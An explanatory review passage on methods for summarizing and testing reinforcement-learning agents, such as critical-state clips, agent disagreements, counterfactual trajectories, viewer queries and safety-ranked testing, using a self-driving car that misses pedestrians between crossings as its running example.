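Suppose the car's learned values are those from the earlier highway example. When someone is on a crossing, braking hard is worth 19 and every other action −100, so the gap between best and worst is 119. When someone steps out between crossings, the car values its actions as it would on an empty road, at 20 for holding speed and 19 for braking hard, so the gap is only 1. The car holds its speed and hits the pedestrian, but its summary shows it stopping at crossings. The diversity variant of HIGHLIGHTS would probably not help, because the clip most similar to this one is likely to show a pedestrian at a crossing, with a much larger gap.

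Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a car that had much the same fault. The pedestrians in its training simulator crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. When the researchers tested the car in a simulator where people walked into the road looking at their phones, it ran them over.

They had suspected the fault before this test. They had trained a second network to generate images of states like those the car had met, then searched for images in which the car expected little future reward. The 16 samples they show suggested that the car had learned about other vehicles, traffic lights and intersections, but it was not about to hit a person in any of them.

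The researchers knew how they had trained the car, but their conclusion was still uncertain until they ran the test. The image generator had learned from recordings of careful pedestrians, so it may have been unable to produce a near miss with a person, whatever the car had learned about people.

### States where two agents disagree

Two good agents may rate the same states as critical and act alike in them, so their separate summaries can look almost identical even if the agents act differently in many other states. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) therefore chooses clips from states where the two agents act differently.

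Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, runs both agents through the same games:

1. One agent, called the Leader, plays. In every state, the program also checks which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would take.
2. When the actions differ, the program lets the Disagreer play on for $h$ steps and records the states it reaches.
3. The program returns the game to the state where the agents disagreed, and the Leader continues.
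4. After ten games, the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which states come up.
5. For each choice of Leader, the program ranks the disagreements and makes clips of the top five, with both agents on screen at once. It rejects clips that overlap too much.

To rank the disagreements, the program rescales each agent's action values so that they run from 0 to 1. It then defines a state's value $V(s)$ as the sum of the two agents' highest rescaled values in that state. A disagreement's importance is

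$$\left|V(s^L_{+h})-V(s^D_{+h})\right|$$

where $s^L_{+h}$ and $s^D_{+h}$ are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach $h$ steps later. In the user studies, $h$ was 5 for Frogger and 10 for a highway simulator. Amitai and Amir compare these later states because agents can disagree strongly about an action and still end up in the same place. For example, one car may overtake on the left and the other on the right.

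Suppose the Disagreer is a second car that brakes for pedestrians anywhere, and both cars' values range from −100 to 20. The first car drives on until it is about to hit the pedestrian. The rescaled value of that state is 1 for the first car and 0 for the second, for a total of 1. The second car stops in time, and the state it reaches has a rescaled value of about 0.99 for both cars, for a total of 1.98. The disagreement's importance is therefore 0.98, out of a possible 2. Using only the first car's values, it would be less than 0.01.

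Comparing the two cars exposes the first car's fault only if the second car doesn't share it. Two cars trained in the same simulator might both drive on, and then they would not disagree. The second car's mistakes can also affect the ranking. If it wrongly predicts a disaster whenever the first car drives over an empty crossing, that disagreement would also score about 1, although viewers would see that nothing happened.

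Swapping roles can also show an agent in states it avoids. The fear-water agent in Frogger would not jump onto the logs in its test games, but with a better player as Leader, a clip could show what the fear-water agent does once it is on a log.

### How well people compared the agents

Amitai and Amir first tested their disagreement summaries with three Frogger agents. The best averaged 110,000 points, one with a shorter view of oncoming cars averaged 55,000, and one with half as much training averaged 50,000. The 74 participants saw either disagreement summaries or HIGHLIGHTS summaries of each pair of agents and chose the better player.

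People who saw disagreements chose correctly significantly more often on all three pairs, including the pair of weaker agents, whose scores were close (p = 0.018). They were not significantly more confident or more satisfied with the summaries. Amitai and Amir had checked beforehand that HIGHLIGHTS summaries were useful for comparing Frogger agents with very different abilities, so the weak results don't mean HIGHLIGHTS was useless in this game.

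Some of the difference may have come from a single misleading clip in the HIGHLIGHTS summary of the best player, in which the frog leapt between logs in a way that viewers described as indecisive. The format also differed, since the disagreement group saw both agents on one screen and the HIGHLIGHTS group saw them in separate videos. A study would also have to show both agents together in critical states to find out how much the choice of states mattered.

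The second study, with 45 participants, had less clear results. Each person saw both kinds of summary for highway cars with different rewards and judged which car had more of a given trait. The disagreement summaries did significantly better for one of the two pairs of cars (p = 0.014), mostly because of a coincidence. In that pair, one car was rewarded for keeping its distance and the other for driving in the bottom lane, but the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the first car showed it only in the bottom lane.

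On one question about the other pair, people did worse when shown disagreements, though not significantly (p = 0.187). One car was rewarded for speed and for keeping a large gap to the vehicle ahead. In some clips its lane was empty, so it drove faster than the other car and seemed to put less weight on distance. The clips correctly showed that the cars acted differently, but viewers could still misread the reason.

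### Taking the agent somewhere new

Viewers who had seen a maze agent's critical states in one room were poor at recognizing how it behaved when it started in another. Frost and colleagues ran that experiment to test their own alternative, counterfactual trajectories, which they generate as follows:

1. Run the agent in its training environment and pause it at a random state.
2. Let a second policy take control for a fixed number of steps and move the agent to a state it would not normally reach.
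3. Return control to the agent and let it continue by its own policy.
4. Show the viewer what it does from there.

Frost and colleagues move the agent to the new state instead of placing it there directly, because a state chosen at random may be unreachable. The second policy is meant to cover all reachable states evenly, since nobody knows which ones will matter after deployment. Writing such a policy by hand is feasible for a maze with four rooms but would be much harder for a city.

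Ten people who had each seen ten counterfactual trajectories recognized the agent's behavior in the new room 36.4 percent of the time, significantly more often than viewers of critical states (14.6 percent). But 36.4 percent was barely better than guessing, so the counterfactual trajectories' main advantage was not misleading people.

Critical states did about as well as counterfactual trajectories on the other task, predicting whether an agent would succeed or fail. Viewers of critical states were right 64.1 percent of the time and viewers of counterfactual trajectories 69.0 percent, which was not a significant difference. Each of the two agents in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, always answering "fail" would have been right 75 percent of the time, more often than any of the groups.

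The first task also gave counterfactual trajectories an advantage, because they were the only clips that showed the agent in the new room. The result supports recording the agent in more places, but it doesn't show that value gaps are a bad way to choose among those recordings. Frost and colleagues chose their recordings at random and suggest that critical states could be used to select them.

For the car, however, selecting by value gap would bring back the original problem, because the pedestrian between crossings would still have a gap of only 1. Random selection could also miss her. If 2 percent of the new recordings contain such a pedestrian, ten random clips have only an 18 percent chance of including at least one.

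The second policy also controls only the car. It can drive to a street where people often cross away from marked crossings, but it can't make anyone step into the road. If the simulated pedestrians never cross there, someone has to change the simulator, as Rupprecht and colleagues did. Frost and colleagues expect their method to help little with states that can't be reached in the training environment, or when actions have different effects everywhere, as they would if every road were icy.

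### Letting the viewer ask

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, let viewers decide which situations to see. Their system turns a question into clips in five steps:

1. An expert defines simple facts that a program can check in any state, such as whether the car is in lane 1 or behind another vehicle.
2. The program records the agent and stores which facts are true in each state.
3. The viewer uses drop-down menus to specify how a clip should start and end, and what should change or stay the same in between.
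4. The program translates her choices into temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events.
5. It reads through the recordings until it finds where a matching clip ends, then reads backward to find where the clip starts. The viewer sees up to four matching clips at a time.

For example, a viewer might want to see the car start in lane 1 behind another vehicle and stay behind a vehicle until it reaches lane 4. The formula is

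$$(\text{lane 1}\land\text{behind})\land X(\text{behind}\;U\;\text{lane 4})$$

where $\land$ means "and", $X$ means "from the next state on" and $U$ means "until". The menus for the highway simulator allow 30,000 different queries.

The search doesn't use value gaps, so a rare event with a small gap is as easy to find as any other. If the car's recordings contain three pedestrians who crossed the road outside a crosswalk, a viewer who asks for them can see all three. If the recordings contain none, the search returns nothing, and she learns that she has no evidence about how the car would act in that situation, which she couldn't learn from a summary of critical states.

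But she has to ask the right question. If she asks for clips in which the car stops for such a pedestrian, she will see only successes. One participant in a study of ASQ-IT made a similar mistake by entering a query to see whether the car would manage the situation or crash. The experimenter had to explain that the system shows only clips that satisfy the query. The viewer also can't ask about pedestrians away from crossings unless the expert has defined a fact for them.

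### Testing a suspicion

Amitai and colleagues first checked whether people with no training in logic could use the system. Forty people answered six multiple-choice questions in which they matched queries to clips or descriptions. About 90 percent of the answers were correct on four of the questions, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring what was supposed to happen in the middle of the clip.

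The second study compared how well ASQ-IT and HIGHLIGHTS helped people find a fault in an agent. The agent, a highway car, was designed to drive normally until it was in lane 2 with another vehicle in the lane just below it on the screen, and then try to collide with other cars. Thirteen graduate students were told about the collisions, watched two clips of them and guessed what triggered the change. Eight then used ASQ-IT to check their guesses, while the other five could watch 40 diverse HIGHLIGHTS clips. Answers scored from 0 to 3, with 3 for an exact answer.

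| System | Average score for first guesses | Average score for final answer | Final answers that were exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group did better at first but worse at the end. Three members included the exact trigger in their first guesses but abandoned it for a more general answer that was only partly right. Members complained that they couldn't find clips to test their ideas. They also wanted to see more of what led up to each event, because many clips showed the moments near a crash but not what had triggered it.

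These results suggest that queries are useful for testing a suspicion, but with 13 people, the difference in final answers could easily be due to chance. All the participants also knew what the fault looked like before they searched for its trigger. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would find a fault they had no reason to suspect.

A passenger who has never thought about pedestrians between crossings is in that position. Amitai and colleagues suggest that people could start with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression of the agent and then use queries to investigate, but the study didn't test this combination. After watching the car stop at several crossings, the passenger might wonder what it does elsewhere, or she might just feel reassured.

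Making questions easier to ask would help only viewers who already have a question. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses language models to match plain-language questions with suitable explanation tools, so viewers don't have to learn a set of menus. In pilot studies for ASQ-IT, however, people's own wording was often too ambiguous to use as a search query. One person, for example, asked to see that "The Frog can hop away from vehicles."

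A program could instead choose clips based on what the viewer probably believes already. A 2025 paper on policy summarization in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* criticizes selection by entropy or value gap for ignoring those beliefs, and uses Bayesian inference to choose states and actions. If a viewer believes the car stops for every pedestrian, a clip of it failing to stop would correct that belief without her having to ask. But the program would need a good estimate of her beliefs and a recording of the failure.

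### Values from outside the agent

The pedestrian's value gap is small only when it is calculated from the car's own values. A tester can avoid this problem by building the test from her own values, but she then has to write down her reward function. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) requires only a safety rule, such as "never enter the lava", and a model of how the environment responds to each action.

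For each action $a$ in a state $s$, their program calculates $e_{opt}(s,a)$, the highest probability of obeying the rule that any policy could still achieve after taking that action. It ranks states by

$$\max_{a,a'}\big(e_{opt}(s,a)-e_{opt}(s,a')\big)$$

This score is again the difference between the best and worst actions, but it uses probabilities from the model instead of the agent's action values. If braking would certainly save the pedestrian and holding speed would certainly kill her, the state scores 1, the maximum, regardless of what the car has learned.

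The program then checks what the agent does in the highest-ranked states, removes from the model the actions the agent didn't choose, and recalculates. If the car doesn't brake, the program marks the state as unsafe and gives more weight to the decisions that lead to it. It also calculates how safe each state would be if the agent took the worst possible action in every state the program hasn't checked. A state that is safe enough even then needs no further testing, provided the model is accurate.

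In a small grid with lava and slippery floors, the program classified all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe, after testing the agent in only 33 of them. Choosing states in random order required testing the agent in almost all of them. The program also tested drone policies designed to be safe, in a simulation with 25,517 states. In the strongest wind, it found 775 states where the drone acted unsafely although it could have acted safely.

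The result is a map of safe and unsafe states, which is more useful to a developer than to a passenger. A summary could show clips of the unsafe states, but Pranger and colleagues didn't test whether that would help people judge an agent. The map would also miss the pedestrian if the model didn't include people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, or if the rule prohibited only collisions with other vehicles.

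Developers can also search for failures directly if they can define what counts as one. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) defined a failure as any collision between a simulated car and a wall. It compared random testing with an adversarial search, which looks for conditions likely to cause a failure. Random testing took a median of about 1,000 episodes to find a crash, while the adversarial search took five. Such a search could find the pedestrian case if it could vary where people cross.

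### What each method needs

Critical-state selection and viewer queries can both work from stored recordings. This is an advantage for physical cars, because nobody can return them to an earlier state. The other methods need a simulator or a model.

| Method | Needs the agent's action values? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Critical states | Yes, or its action probabilities | Recordings or a simulator |
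| Disagreements | Yes, and those of the second agent | A second agent, and a simulator that can return to an earlier state |
| Counterfactual trajectories | No | A simulator, and a policy that can reach new states |
| Viewer queries | No | Recordings, facts defined by an expert, and a viewer with a question |
| Safety ranking | No | A model of the environment, a safety rule, and a way to check the agent's action in any state |
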